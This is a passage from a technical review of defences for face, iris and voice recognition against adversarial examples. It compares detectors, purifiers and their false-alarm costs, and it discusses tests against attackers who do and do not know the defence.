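Statistical tests on pixels check whether inputs come from the same distribution as normal images. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two collections of images are. Xu and colleagues note that the version proposed for adversarial examples needs a large set of both legitimate and adversarial inputs and cannot test a single image, which makes it unusable for checking individual login attempts.

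Other detectors examine an image's frequency content. A Fourier transform breaks the whole image into waves, much as JPEG compression does block by block, and measures the strength of each. The pixel changes made by an attack differ from image to image, but they may alter the wave strengths in a consistent way. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained a separate simple classifier on these strengths for each attack, using photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The classifiers detected the gradient-sign attack and its iterated forms well, but did little better than guessing against two attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

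Researchers disagree about how attacks change an image's frequencies. *FeatureLens* describes adversarial perturbations as amplifying fine detail, whereas *DE-FIVE* (2026), a detector for malicious images sent as prompts to AI models, assumes that attacked images have less of it. Both may be right about particular attacks. A detector trained on examples can learn either pattern, but an operator who only refused images with unusually strong fine detail could miss attacks that reduce it.

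The most direct approach is to train a binary detector on clean and attacked inputs. The detector can be a neural network that takes the raw image, or a much smaller classifier that takes measurements of it. *FeatureLens* reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, and two describe its edges and texture. The last number measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images, using a version of maximum mean discrepancy adapted to single images. The classifiers that use these numbers have only 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, so they could run on a phone.

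*FeatureLens* also offers a proof that clean and adversarial images are separable in this space, but the proof only constructs a boundary between one clean image and its altered copy, which is possible for any two points that differ. It does not show that a single boundary would work for all images. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results, which come from general images rather than faces.

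### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues introduced feature squeezing, which compares the model's answer to an input with its answer to a filtered copy. The filters are simple ones, such as rounding and median smoothing, and a large change suggests that the answer depended on a delicate perturbation. For a classifier $g$ that outputs a probability for each label, and filters $T_1, T_2, \dots$, the score is

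$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \max_k \; \lVert g(x) - g(T_k(x)) \rVert_1$$

The norm adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The score is 0 if filtering changes nothing and 2 if all the probability moves from one label to another. Xu and colleagues take the maximum score across filters because an operator does not know which attack to expect, and different filters undo different perturbations. But the maximum also selects the filter that does the most damage to a genuine input, so adding filters can increase false alarms.

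A face matcher produces a similarity instead of a list of probabilities, so the natural equivalent is the change in similarity to the reference photograph $r$:

$$\mathrm{score}(x, r) = \max_k \; \lvert s(x, r) - s(T_k(x), r) \rvert$$

Suppose an operator uses one filter and refuses any input whose similarity to the reference changes by more than 0.15 when filtered. An impostor's perturbed photograph has a similarity of 0.52 to the victim's reference, above the match threshold of 0.34. Filtering lowers the similarity to 0.21, a change of 0.31, so the system refuses the input. A genuine user's similarity falls from 0.60 to 0.55, a change of only 0.05, so the system accepts the input.

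In this example, filtering alone would have stopped the impostor, because 0.21 is below the match threshold. Comparing the scores before and after filtering helps more when the filter removes only part of the perturbation. If the similarity had fallen from 0.52 to 0.36, the filtered photograph would still have matched, but the gap of 0.16 would have triggered the detector. Comparison also affects honest users less, because the system can use the original photograph to match anyone who passes the check. The filter's damage to the photograph then matters only when it is large enough to trigger the detector.

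The operator can set the threshold using only legitimate inputs. Xu and colleagues chose the value that no more than 5% of legitimate inputs exceeded. This value depends heavily on the model and the filters. It was 0.0029 for their best detector on handwritten digits and 1.21 for their best on ImageNet. If a filter distorts images too much, no threshold is useful. When they rounded small colour photographs to one bit per channel, the answers for legitimate images changed so much that the threshold rose to 1.9997 out of a possible 2, and the detector caught about 1% of successful attacks. An operator would have to measure how much each filter changes the answers for its own users' photographs before choosing one. Each filter also adds a query, so a detector with three filters needs four queries per decision.

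More elaborate filters can replace rounding and smoothing. MagNet makes a similar comparison using its autoencoder. For voices, Bai and colleagues compare the verification score before and after purification, and set the threshold on clean recordings to give a chosen false alarm rate. Their 2026 detector therefore needs only the recogniser's scores when in use.

A detector of this kind can work with labels alone. Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Iris Examples Using Wavelet Decomposition*, split an iris image into sub-bands, each holding detail of a certain fineness and direction. They assume that attacks mostly add fine detail, while iris recognition relies on coarser patterns. Their first detector sets a random selection of the medium and fine sub-bands to zero, rebuilds the image and classifies it again. It repeats this several times and flags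 the input if most of the rebuilt images get a different label from the original.

Their other two detectors use autoencoders to choose which sub-bands to discard. Each sub-band has its own autoencoder, trained on clean images. The detector divides the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the new image by its average error on clean images, then discards the sub-bands with the highest ratios, since the attacker probably altered those most. All three detectors check only whether the label changes, which is less informative than a score. A similarity that fell from 0.52 to 0.36 would still count as a match, so it would raise no alarm.

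### Detectors that read hidden layers

Many well-known detectors use the model's internal behavior to measure how unusual an input is. Some compare the activations it produces with those of normal inputs, while Bayesian uncertainty detection switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the predictions still agree. Black-box operators cannot use either method because they cannot read the activations or alter the network.

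It is unclear how much the operator loses by not having access to the classifier's hidden layers. Harder and colleagues could detect the attacks that make the smallest changes only when they also applied the Fourier transform to the network's hidden layers. But *FaceGuard* found that the intermediate features of face recognition models mainly represent identity and do not seem to contain much that distinguishes attacks. If so, hidden layers may be less useful for detecting attacks on face recognition than on object recognition, though *FaceGuard* reported this finding while comparing its own detector with rivals that use such features.

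### Why detectors miss new attacks

A binary detector learns whatever features separate the clean and attacked examples in its training data. These need not be features that all attacks share, if there are any. In one of *FaceGuard*'s experiments, a neural network trained on three gradient-based attacks classified 92 to 95% of images correctly when tested on the same attacks. Its accuracy fell to 69% on AdvFaces, an attack that uses a neural network to generate its perturbations, and to about 50% on two others, which is no better than guessing because half of the test images were attacks.

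The differences between the attacks explain these results. Gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD change every pixel, while AdvFaces concentrates its changes around the eyes, nose and mouth. GFLM, one of the two attacks on which the detector did no better than guessing, warps the shape of the face instead of adding a pattern, so a detector that has learned to detect added noise may miss the change.

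Badly assembled training data can cause a similar failure. If the genuine faces come from one collection and the attacks from another, a detector can learn to tell the collections apart by their cameras or lighting. This is a particular risk for unified detectors, which look for several kinds of attack at once. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) covers masks and printed photographs as well as edited, adversarial and AI-generated faces, and criticises earlier datasets for simply mixing existing ones. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a better dataset, in which every person appears under every type of attack. These detectors work from the face image, so a black-box operator could use them.

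### Training without known attacks

*FaceGuard* is self-supervised, which here means that it creates its own attack examples during training. A generator $G$ takes a real face $x$ and a list of random numbers $z$, and produces a perturbation to add to the face. Its training rewards it for making a face matcher fail to recognise the person, for keeping the change small, and for producing a realistic image. It also rewards variety, measured by how much the perturbation changes when the random numbers change:

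$$\frac{\lVert G(x, z_1) - G(x, z_2) \rVert_1}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert_1}$$

While the generator trains, a detector learns to distinguish its output from real faces. Because the generator keeps changing, the detector trains on many more kinds of perturbation than a fixed set of attacks would contain. The detector's accuracy on AdvFaces was 52% when the researchers trained it on the output of a finished generator, and 99.8% when they trained the two together.

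The generator also has to fool a separate network, called a discriminator, that judges whether its images are realistic, but it does not try to fool the detector. When the researchers used one network as both discriminator and detector, the generator learned to produce images that the network could not tell from real faces, and the network ended up guessing.

Once trained, *FaceGuard*'s detector needs only the image. The researchers trained it with FaceNet as a stand-in matcher and tested it on attacks designed to evade ArcFace. The generator still limits what the detector learns because it adds patterns to faces but does not warp them. Of the 46 attacks the detector missed in the main test, 44 were warped faces from GFLM. The researchers also trained the generator only for dodging, so the results do not show how well the detector would catch impersonation.

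In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) detect attacks without using a matcher. They alter real faces with three kinds of artificial pattern and train a detector to recognise the altered copies. Two of the patterns imitate gradient-based attacks by changing single pixels or small blocks in random directions. The third adds small patches of gradually changing colour around the eyes, nose and mouth to imitate the slight colour errors that attacks made by generative networks tend to leave there. The detector scores each region of the face separately and uses the score of the most suspicious one, because a single abnormal spot is enough to reveal an attack. Training requires no examples of real attacks, but the patterns are based on two known families of attack, so the detector may miss attacks that leave different traces.

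One-class detectors go further and learn only what genuine inputs look like. *SRL-MAD* (2026) does this for morphs, which are blends of two people's faces that can match both of them. In natural images, the strength of the frequencies falls off smoothly from coarse to fine. The method fits this smooth decline for each face and subtracts it:

$$R(u, v) = \log S(u, v) - B(\rho)$$

Here $S(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with horizontal and vertical frequencies $u$ and $v$, $\rho$ is its overall frequency, and $B$ is the fitted decline. An autoencoder then models what remains and provides the score. Morphing differs from adversarial perturbation, so the method would need separate testing on adversarial faces. With any one-class detector, an image from a new camera or of an unusual but genuine face can also look as abnormal as an attack.

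The detectors differ in what they need for setup as well as in use:

| Detector | Built for | Needs in use | Needs for setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder and colleagues, input version | Small photographs | Image | Clean and attacked images |
| *FeatureLens* | General images | Image | Clean and attacked images |
| *FaceGuard* | Faces | Image | Real faces and a stand-in matcher |
| Wang and colleagues | Faces | Image | Real faces |
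| *SRL-MAD* | Face morphs | Image | Genuine faces |
| Xu and colleagues | General images | Model's probabilities | Clean images |
| Bai and colleagues | Voices | Model's scores | Clean speech and a stand-in recogniser |
| Soleymani and colleagues | Irises | Model's labels | Clean images for two of three versions |
| *Pulling Back the Curtain* | General images | Hidden layers | Images without attack examples |

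### Most alarms are false

Attacks are rare in most biometric systems, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest people. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of genuine attempts that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1 - p)}$$

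Suppose one attempt in 100,000 is an attack, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 10 million attempts, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 genuine attempts, or 99,999, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is for an actual attack.

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that to one in 106. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine attempt in 105,000.

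Published detectors are far from this. Xu and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 5%. With the same detection rate, that would make about one alarm in 5,300 real. They warn that a detector with many false positives is useless for many security tasks because most inputs are benign. *FaceGuard* wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real faces, or 0.3%, which would make about one alarm in 320 real. Even if it had flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,000. Showing that the rate was below one in 105,000 would take about 315,000 genuine samples with no false alarms.

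Accuracy figures hide this problem because researchers usually test on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, as Xu and colleagues, *FeatureLens* and *FaceGuard* did. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs is 97% accurate on such a test.

Repeated alarms are more informative than a single one. In the example above, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, so after two alarms in a row the probability would be about one in 12. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often won't be. *FaceGuard* tends to flag real faces in extreme poses, so a person holding the phone at an odd angle may trigger it repeatedly.

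### What refusal costs

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. Asking someone for another photograph takes a few seconds, so a bank might tolerate 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Locking the account or sending every alarm to an investigator would be a much greater burden.

If the recognition system wrongly rejects 2% of genuine attempts and the detector independently refuses 1%, about 3% of genuine attempts fail. The same people may be rejected repeatedly. Jain and colleagues report that face recognition already rejects more genuine users as the time since enrolment grows, especially younger people, and that poor image quality increases errors. A detector that reacts to unusual images could cause some of these people to be rejected even more often.

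A second attempt in better light will help some users, but others will need a different way to prove who they are. Passwords and identity cards bring back the weaknesses that biometrics were supposed to remove. Jain and colleagues note that attackers can trick people into revealing passwords, watch them type or steal their cards. Many poor people in developing countries have no identity documents, so a refusal without another option could cut them off from healthcare or government benefits. One alternative is a second biometric trait, such as fingerprints or irises. Recognition based on these holds up better over time than face recognition, but the operator must have enrolled the user's second trait in advance.

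The system can also avoid some refusals by purifying the faces it flags, as *FaceGuard* does.

In a dodging attack, a traveller perturbs their appearance so that a camera searching for people on a watchlist finds no match. Discarding the suspicious image would let the attack succeed, so the operator has to send it to a person for review or stop the traveller for another photograph. Attackers may also trigger a refusal on purpose if the fallback, such as a password, is easier to defeat than the face check.

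## Tests with attacks built without regard to the defence

The simplest way to test an external defence is to build adversarial examples against the recognition model alone, put the defence in front of the model, and count how many examples still work. Most of the purification and detection figures given so far come from such tests. They need few resources, and researchers can compare many defences on one set of examples.

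A test with attacks built without regard to the defence gives an upper limit on how well the defence works. An attacker who knows about the defence can submit the same examples as one who doesn't, and can also try others, so the better-informed attacker should do at least as well. An operator can therefore rule out a defence that fails. A defence that passes will probably stop attackers who reuse old examples or don't consider that there might be a defence. The test can also show how the defence affects honest users if the researchers run the defence on unaltered inputs and report the errors.

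### A defence for a sealed face classifier

In *Defending Black Box Facial Recognition Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, Theagarajan and Bhanu (2020) designed a defence that treats the face classifier as a black box. In 2021 they extended it to pictures of clothing, vehicles and traffic signs, and tested it on faces again. The description below follows the 2021 version, in which the operator sees only the classifier's top answer, not its scores.

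The classifier assigns every photograph to one of 100 celebrities from the MS-Celeb collection. It correctly identified the person in 90.32% of unaltered test photographs. The researchers chose celebrities with at least 100 pictures each and discarded pictures with extreme poses or sunglasses. This is closed-set classification, so the results apply only loosely to a matcher with a threshold.

The operator first trains a substitute model, knowing only that the classifier recognises faces and has 100 labels. To get training data, the researchers sent the classifier photographs of other celebrities and labelled each photograph with whichever of the 100 names the classifier assigned to it. They collected 3,000 photographs per label, which implies about 300,000 queries. The substitute correctly named 74.58% of the test photographs, even though its training set was meant to exclude all 100 celebrities.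 Adding half of the classifier's own training photographs raised this only to 76.40%.

The operator also trains a Bayesian neural network on the same labelled photographs. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, so each random draw of the weights produces a slightly different network. Measuring uncertainty this way normally requires access to the recognition model, but here the operator measures the uncertainty of a separate network that they own.

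For each image, the defence draws $S$ networks. If $\hat g_i$ is the list of label probabilities from draw $i$, and $\bar g$ is the average list, the two measures of uncertainty are

$$U_a = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\Big(\mathrm{diag}(\hat g_i) - \hat g_i\,\hat g_i^{\top}\Big), \qquad U_e = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}(\hat g_i - \bar g)(\hat g_i - \bar g)^{\top}$$

The aleatoric uncertainty $U_a$ is high when the individual networks give probabilities far from 0 and 1, and the epistemic uncertainty $U_e$ is high when the probabilities differ widely between networks. If network $i$ gives a label the probability $p_i$, the label's diagonal entry in $U_a$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and its diagonal entry in $U_e$ is the variance of $p_i$. If every network gives the label a probability of 0.5, the entries are 0.25 and 0. If half of the networks give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the entries are 0.09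 and 0.16.

The defence compares each uncertainty with a threshold:

$$T_1 = \mu_a - 3\sigma_a, \qquad T_2 = \mu_e - 3\sigma_e$$

To set the thresholds, the researchers attacked the substitute with the smallest possible budget, one level out of 255. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each uncertainty over the resulting images. An image counts as adversarial if either uncertainty is above its threshold. If the uncertainties follow a bell curve, each threshold catches about 99.9% of these very weak attacks.

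However, clean images are not used to set the thresholds. A photograph whose pixel values have each changed by at most one level is almost identical to the original, so many clean photographs may have uncertainties in the same range. By contrast, Xu and colleagues set the threshold for feature squeezing using only legitimate inputs.

Images that look adversarial go to several purifiers at once. The ones tested on faces were MagNet, PixelDefend and ShieldNets, which is an earlier generative purifier from the same laboratory. The defence averages their outputs pixel by pixel:

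$$x^{(j+1)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k\big(x^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $P_k$ is one of the $K$ purifiers and $x^{(j)}$ is the image after $j$ rounds. The Bayesian network checks the average. If both uncertainties are below their thresholds, the image goes to the classifier. Otherwise it goes through another round. Face images get at most four rounds, because further rounds hardly changed them. The system rejects any image that still looks adversarial after that. An image that looks clean at the first check skips the purifiers.

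The 2021 paper also includes a proof that purification has a limit. If the classifier's loss $L$ is continuous and the purifier's output stays within the budget region $\Delta$ around the clean image $X$, no purifier can achieve a lower loss than it would by always moving the image to $X + \beta_0$, where

$$\beta_0 = \arg\min_{\beta \in \Delta} L(X + \beta, Y; \theta)$$

The loss has a minimum because it is a continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Theagarajan and Bhanu's results suggest that an image can stop changing before it reaches this minimum, although they conclude that it has reached it by then. The region includes the clean image, so the minimum loss can't be higher than the clean image's loss. The classifier should therefore be about as accurate on images at the minimum as on clean ones, but it classified 90% of clean images correctly and did much worse on the purified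 ones.

### Results with transferred attacks

For the main tests, Theagarajan and Bhanu gave the attacker a substitute model with the same architecture and training data as the defender's. They used three gradient attacks to build adversarial examples on the substitute, then passed these examples to the defended classifier. The attacks were PGD, IFGSM and BIM, which all repeat the gradient-sign step. Theagarajan and Bhanu had also used these three attacks to set the defence's thresholds and number of rounds, so these tests did not include an unfamiliar kind of attack. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong name, so the aim was closer to dodging than to impersonation.

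The budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 allow each pixel value to move by about 13, 26 and 51 levels out of 255. The table gives the share of attacked faces that the classifier named correctly under PGD:

| Budget | 2020, no defence | 2020, with defence | 2021, no defence | 2021, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25.08% | 68.09% | 22.03% | 65.78% |
| 0.1 | 20.40% | 63.71% | 17.94% | 62.97% |
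| 0.2 | 5.62% | 41.37% | – | – |

The classifiers in the two papers had different architectures, so the close agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one network. At the smallest budget, the defence restored roughly two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. The classifier still misidentified about a third of the attacked faces, compared with a tenth of unaltered ones.

Combining purifiers added little in the 2021 face tests. The combination beat the best single purifier by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the attack and budget, while results typically varied by about three points between runs. A defender who knows nothing about the classifier's training data is apparently not much worse off than one who has half of the training photographs. Having those photographs raised accuracy under PGD from 65.78% to 70.61% at the smaller budget, but lowered it slightly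 at the larger one.

### Wrong names that look clean

The uncertainty check is meant to alert the operator when purification has failed. In the 2021 test with PGD at a budget of 0.1, the average uncertainty after purification was 0.0535 for aleatoric uncertainty (threshold 0.0572) and 0.0529 for epistemic uncertainty (threshold 0.0620). Both averages were low enough to count as clean, yet the classifier misidentified 37% of the faces.

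The paper's tables give accuracy and average uncertainty but not the number of misnamed faces the system would have accepted, which is what an operator needs. The aleatoric values had a standard deviation of 0.0068, so if they followed a bell curve, the system would still have rejected about 29% of images for exceeding that threshold. If those were mostly the misnamed faces, few faces would have been accepted under a wrong name. If rejection had nothing to do with whether the name was right, roughly a quarter of all attacked faces would have been.

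The Bayesian network and the classifier may rely on different features, because the Bayesian network learned from the classifier's outputs without seeing its weights or training data. Theagarajan and Bhanu note that an image can therefore be adversarial to the Bayesian network but not to the classifier, though they expect this to happen only to a small share of images near a decision boundary. An image that is adversarial only to the classifier would be more dangerous, because it would pass the check and still be misidentified.

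The check worked better against strong attacks. In the 2020 test with a budget of 0.2, purification failed on most images, but the average uncertainty exceeded the thresholds, so the system would have rejected a typical image.

### What happens to clean faces

The 2021 paper does not report how often the complete system rejects clean faces. Two of its results bear on this rate, but neither is enough to determine it.

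One test covers the Bayesian detector alone, on a mixture of adversarial and non-adversarial faces. With IFGSM at a budget of 0.05, the paper lists an accuracy of 72.93%, false positives of 20.15% and false negatives of 6.92%. These sum to 100%, so they must be shares of all the images. If half the images were non-adversarial, the detector wrongly flagged about 40% of those. Flagged faces go to the purifiers and may pass a later check, so the final rejection rate for non-adversarial faces should be lower.

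When the researchers raised the budget to 0.2, false positives fell to 4.91% of images. That is odd, because a stronger attack should not change how the detector treats unaltered faces. The other result may explain this, because "non-adversarial" there means an image that the attacker altered but that failed to fool the classifier. The paper reports 562 such faces, or 25.8% of the 2,177 test photographs, which matches the classifier's accuracy under that attack. If the term has the same meaning in the detector test, at least some of the false positives were failed attacks.

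After one round of purification, the classifier gave 15 of the 562 faces (2.7%) a different name than before, which suggests that a single round does limited damage. But a clean face could go through as many as four rounds, and the test did not check whether the original names were correct.

Theagarajan and Bhanu defend the high false positive rate by arguing that missing an attack does more harm than flagging a harmless image. That may be true of a single mistake, but in a login system the false alarms would vastly outnumber the attacks.

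### Query attacks on the undefended classifier

The 2021 paper also tests the defence against six query attacks. Five of them (SimBA, NES, NAttack, SPSA and ZOO) use the classifier's scores, which the researchers supplied. The sixth, the Boundary Attack, needs only the classifier's decisions. Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries per image with a budget of 0.1. The defence raised the classifier's accuracy on the attacked faces from 11.35–19.18% to 55.72–63.90%.

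These figures don't measure how well the defence resists attackers who send queries, because the researchers ran all six attacks on the classifier with the defence removed and then passed the finished images through the defence. This makes the experiment another transfer test, and its results are close to those for the gradient attacks at the same budget. In practice, the attacker could reach the classifier only through the defence, so every answer would reflect the purification and rejection steps. This might confuse the attacker's search, but the search could also continue until the defended system gave a wrong name. In the test, it ended once the undefended classifier was fooled.

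### How long the defence took to break

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows nothing about the defence. Theagarajan and Bhanu also measured how long it took to create 50 successful attacks when the attacker knew some or all of it, using two graphics processors and a budget of 0.1. They ran this test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of things such as animals and vehicles, and reported no equivalent test on faces.

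| What the attacker knew | Time with IFGSM | Time with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 38 hours | 34 hours |
| One of the three purifiers | 14 to 28 hours | 14 to 25 hours |
| Two of the three purifiers | 6.7 to 9.6 hours | 5.4 to 8.3 hours |
| The Bayesian detector only | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The Bayesian detector only, with one forced round of purification | 34 hours | 31 hours |
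| The detector and all three purifiers | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Full knowledge of the defence made the attacks about 300 times faster to produce. With PGD, each attack took about 7 seconds instead of 41 minutes. The attacker still didn't have the classifier's weights and built the attacks on a substitute classifier.

Knowing the detector helped far more than knowing any of the purifiers because the detector decides whether the purifiers run at all. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that changes the label and also satisfies

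$$U_a(x + \delta) < T_1 \quad \text{and} \quad U_e(x + \delta) < T_2$$

An image that meets these conditions goes to the classifier unpurified. The conditions also force the perturbation to be weak, and Theagarajan and Bhanu found that one round of purification removed it. When they purified every image at least once, the time needed by an attacker who knew only the detector rose from minutes back to more than 30 hours.

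Forced purification alters every honest user's photograph, so the operator loses the benefit of purifying only suspicious ones. The paper lists a test of forced purification only against an attacker who knew just the detector, so it remains untested against one who knows the whole defence. An attacker with that knowledge could look for a perturbation that survives purification, and might need much less than 30 hours.

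The attack times are hard to turn into a general measure of security because they depend on the hardware and on how efficiently the researchers wrote their attacks. They also do not show how many attempts failed. Even the longest time, 38 hours on two graphics processors, is feasible for someone with a serious reason to get past a face check. Theagarajan and Bhanu suggest limiting the number of queries to slow attackers down further.

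### Purifiers in front of a face matcher

*FaceGuard* comes closer to a deployed system because it protects a matcher with a threshold. The researchers tested the matcher ArcFace on about 485,000 genuine pairs, each consisting of two photographs of the same person, from 1,680 people in the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. They altered one photograph in each pair with six dodging attacks designed to evade ArcFace, then counted how many pairs still matched at a false match rate of 0.1%.

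Without a defence, ArcFace matched 99.82% of the unaltered pairs and an average of 34.27% of the attacked ones. The attacks differed greatly in strength. Only 0.17% of pairs still matched after AdvFaces and 4.91% after PGD, but 68% matched after the warping attack GFLM and 70% after SemanticAdv, which edits facial attributes. The researchers then compared their own purifier with five others:

| Purifier | Unaltered pairs matched | Attacked pairs matched |
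|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82% | 34.27% |
| MagNet | 94.47% | 38.32% |
| Defense-GAN | 96.78% | 39.21% |
| Feature Distillation (JPEG-based) | 94.64% | 41.77% |
| A-VAE (autoencoder) | 93.71% | 51.99% |
| NRP (autoencoder) | 97.54% | 61.44% |
| *FaceGuard* | 99.81% | 77.46% |

In *FaceGuard*'s test, MagNet caused ArcFace to miss an extra 5.4% of genuine pairs when there was no attack, and restored only 4.1% of pairs when there was one. Yet in the celebrity test described above, MagNet raised accuracy under PGD from 22% to 62%. Neither test used attacks that took MagNet into account, so that can't explain the difference. But *FaceGuard*'s attacks include warped and edited faces, and matching a face at a strict threshold is harder than choosing the likeliest of 100 names. In the celebrity test, MagNet could also purify an image up to four times. It is unclear how much each of these mattered,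 but the results show that a purifier's success in one such test is a poor guide to its success in another.

*FaceGuard* hardly affected honest users because it purifies only the faces that its detector flags. The effect would probably be larger in everyday use. Kilany and Mahfouz report that accuracy on this collection of photographs has risen above 99.8%, so it contains few borderline matches that a defence could spoil.

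The system was also much better at detecting these attacks than at recovering the person's identity. The detector classified 99.81% of real and attacked faces correctly, but only 77.46% of attacked pairs matched after purification. The paper gives only the average for purification, so the warped and edited faces that ArcFace could already match may account for a good part of the 77.46%.

The same comparison included four ways of retraining ArcFace to make it more robust. The retrained versions matched only 11 to 18% of attacked pairs, which is worse than no defence. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training was the most robust defence they compared. The two studies used different attacks and training methods, so it is unclear how much an operator loses by being unable to retrain the model.

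### Face detectors that read the recognition model

*FaceGuard* also retested several earlier detectors. One, published in 2019 by Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, examines the responses of filters inside the recognition network. The group's earlier paper, *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), had examined how vulnerable face recognition networks are. Another detector, published by Massoli and colleagues in 2020, has two versions, which process the network's internal features with different kinds of neural network. The results help to show what a black-box operator, who can't use such detectors, is missing.

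When trained on all six attacks, the detector by Goswami's group averaged 79% accuracy, ranging from 91% on PGD to 53% on warped faces, barely better than guessing. The two versions of the detector by Massoli's group averaged 69% and 70%. An ordinary neural network that looked only at the image, trained on the same six attacks, averaged 97.5%, so access to the recognition model brought no advantage in this comparison.

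Training on more attacks did not always help either. One of Massoli's versions, trained on three gradient-based attacks, correctly classified 78% of images in the FGSM test. When its training also covered the other three attacks, its accuracy rose from 56% to 88% on AdvFaces but fell to 64% on FGSM. Its accuracy on warped and edited faces stayed close to chance.

Researchers promoting their own methods produced these results for rival detectors, which may have done better in the settings they were designed for. *FaceGuard* argues that those settings were too easy, because earlier face-attack detectors had worked only when tested on the same limited group of people used in training.

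### Wavelet defences for irises

Soleymani and colleagues tested their three wavelet detectors on 3,040 iris images from 231 people. Their recognition system used a fixed set of filters to turn each image into a binary code. Because the researchers could not pass gradients back through this step, they trained a neural network to imitate it and built the attacks on that network. An attack counted as successful if more than 32% of the bits in the altered image's code differed from the original's.

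The attacks stopped as soon as they crossed the 32% limit, so the detectors were tested on perturbations that barely worked. Removing even part of such a perturbation could restore the original result. An attack that continued past the limit might have been harder to detect.

The detectors split each image into 16 sub-bands. The best detector discards the most suspicious sub-bands and cleans the rest with autoencoders. It scored 81.65% against the gradient-sign attack, 77.59% against the iterated form of that attack, and 84.36% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. MagNet and JPEG compression scored between 45% and 61%.

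These scores are more likely to be the share of attacks detected than overall accuracies. Half of the test images were clean, so a detector that accepted every image would have an overall accuracy of about 50%, but the same detector scored 12.91% against the gradient-sign attack when it discarded only one sub-band. The paper lists performance without an attack separately, at 98.07% when the detector discards six sub-bands.

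The best number of sub-bands to discard also depends on the attack. It was six for the two gradient-sign attacks and five for DeepFool, and the headline scores use the best number for each. An operator doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose one setting for all of them. Discarding six lowers the DeepFool score to 78.25%, while discarding five lowers the gradient-sign scores to 62.12% and 57.74%.

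The simplest of the three detectors discards sub-bands at random and takes a majority vote, and it needs many votes to work well. With up to five sub-bands discarded, it scored 32.38% against the gradient-sign attack with three rebuilds of the image and 76.08% with 30. With 30 rebuilds, the operator would need 31 queries for each decision.

### Purified voices

The 2026 voice study by Bai and colleagues covers more kinds of attack than the single comparison described earlier. They used 4,000 pairs of recordings and built three gradient attacks directly on the speaker recognition model, each with up to 200 steps. At 200 steps, the equal error rate without a defence was about 81% for all three attacks. The learned noise reduced it to 3.2% to 3.7%, and AudioPure and plain Gaussian noise did almost as well, with rates of 3.5% to 4.0%.

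The comparison also included FAKEBOB, a score-based query attack that tries to get an impostor accepted as a chosen speaker. It succeeded in 76.6% of attempts without a defence and in 3.4% with the learned noise. A neural codec called AcademiCodec reduced the success rate to 2.4%, equal to the best result of any defence. An operator who looked only at these results could easily pick the wrong defence, because against a 50-step gradient attack the same codec left an equal error rate of 8.65%, about twice that of the learned noise, and it had the worst error rate of all on clean speech.

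Bai and colleagues also tested their detector, which compares scores before and after purification, with a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of clean trials. It caught 96.6% of attacks made with 50-step PGD when it used the learned noise, and 94.55% when it used plain noise.

The study also shows that these tests are a poor guide to how defences perform against attackers who adapt. Plain noise and AudioPure both kept the equal error rate just under 4% against a 50-step gradient attack built on the speaker model alone. When Bai and colleagues repeated the attack and calculated the gradients through the defence as well as the model, the rate rose to 10.40% with AudioPure and 41.60% with plain noise.

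## Tests with attackers who know the defence

Security researchers test defences against attackers who know the design because of results like those in the last of Bai and colleagues' voice tests, where plain noise failed as a defence.

### Why tests assume a known design

The convention comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because an operator can replace a stolen key in minutes, while replacing a stolen design may take months. Designs also leak through manuals, patents, former employees and copies of the product.

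Most input filters have nothing like a cipher's secret key. If a system compresses every photograph at the same quality, an attacker who learns that setting knows the whole defence. A random transformation comes closer to having a key, because nobody can predict its random choices. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, the defence and the probabilities of its random choices, but not the choices themselves. The resemblance to a key is limited, because a single perturbation may work for most of the choices a defence could make, whereas a nearly correct guess at a cipher's key is useless.

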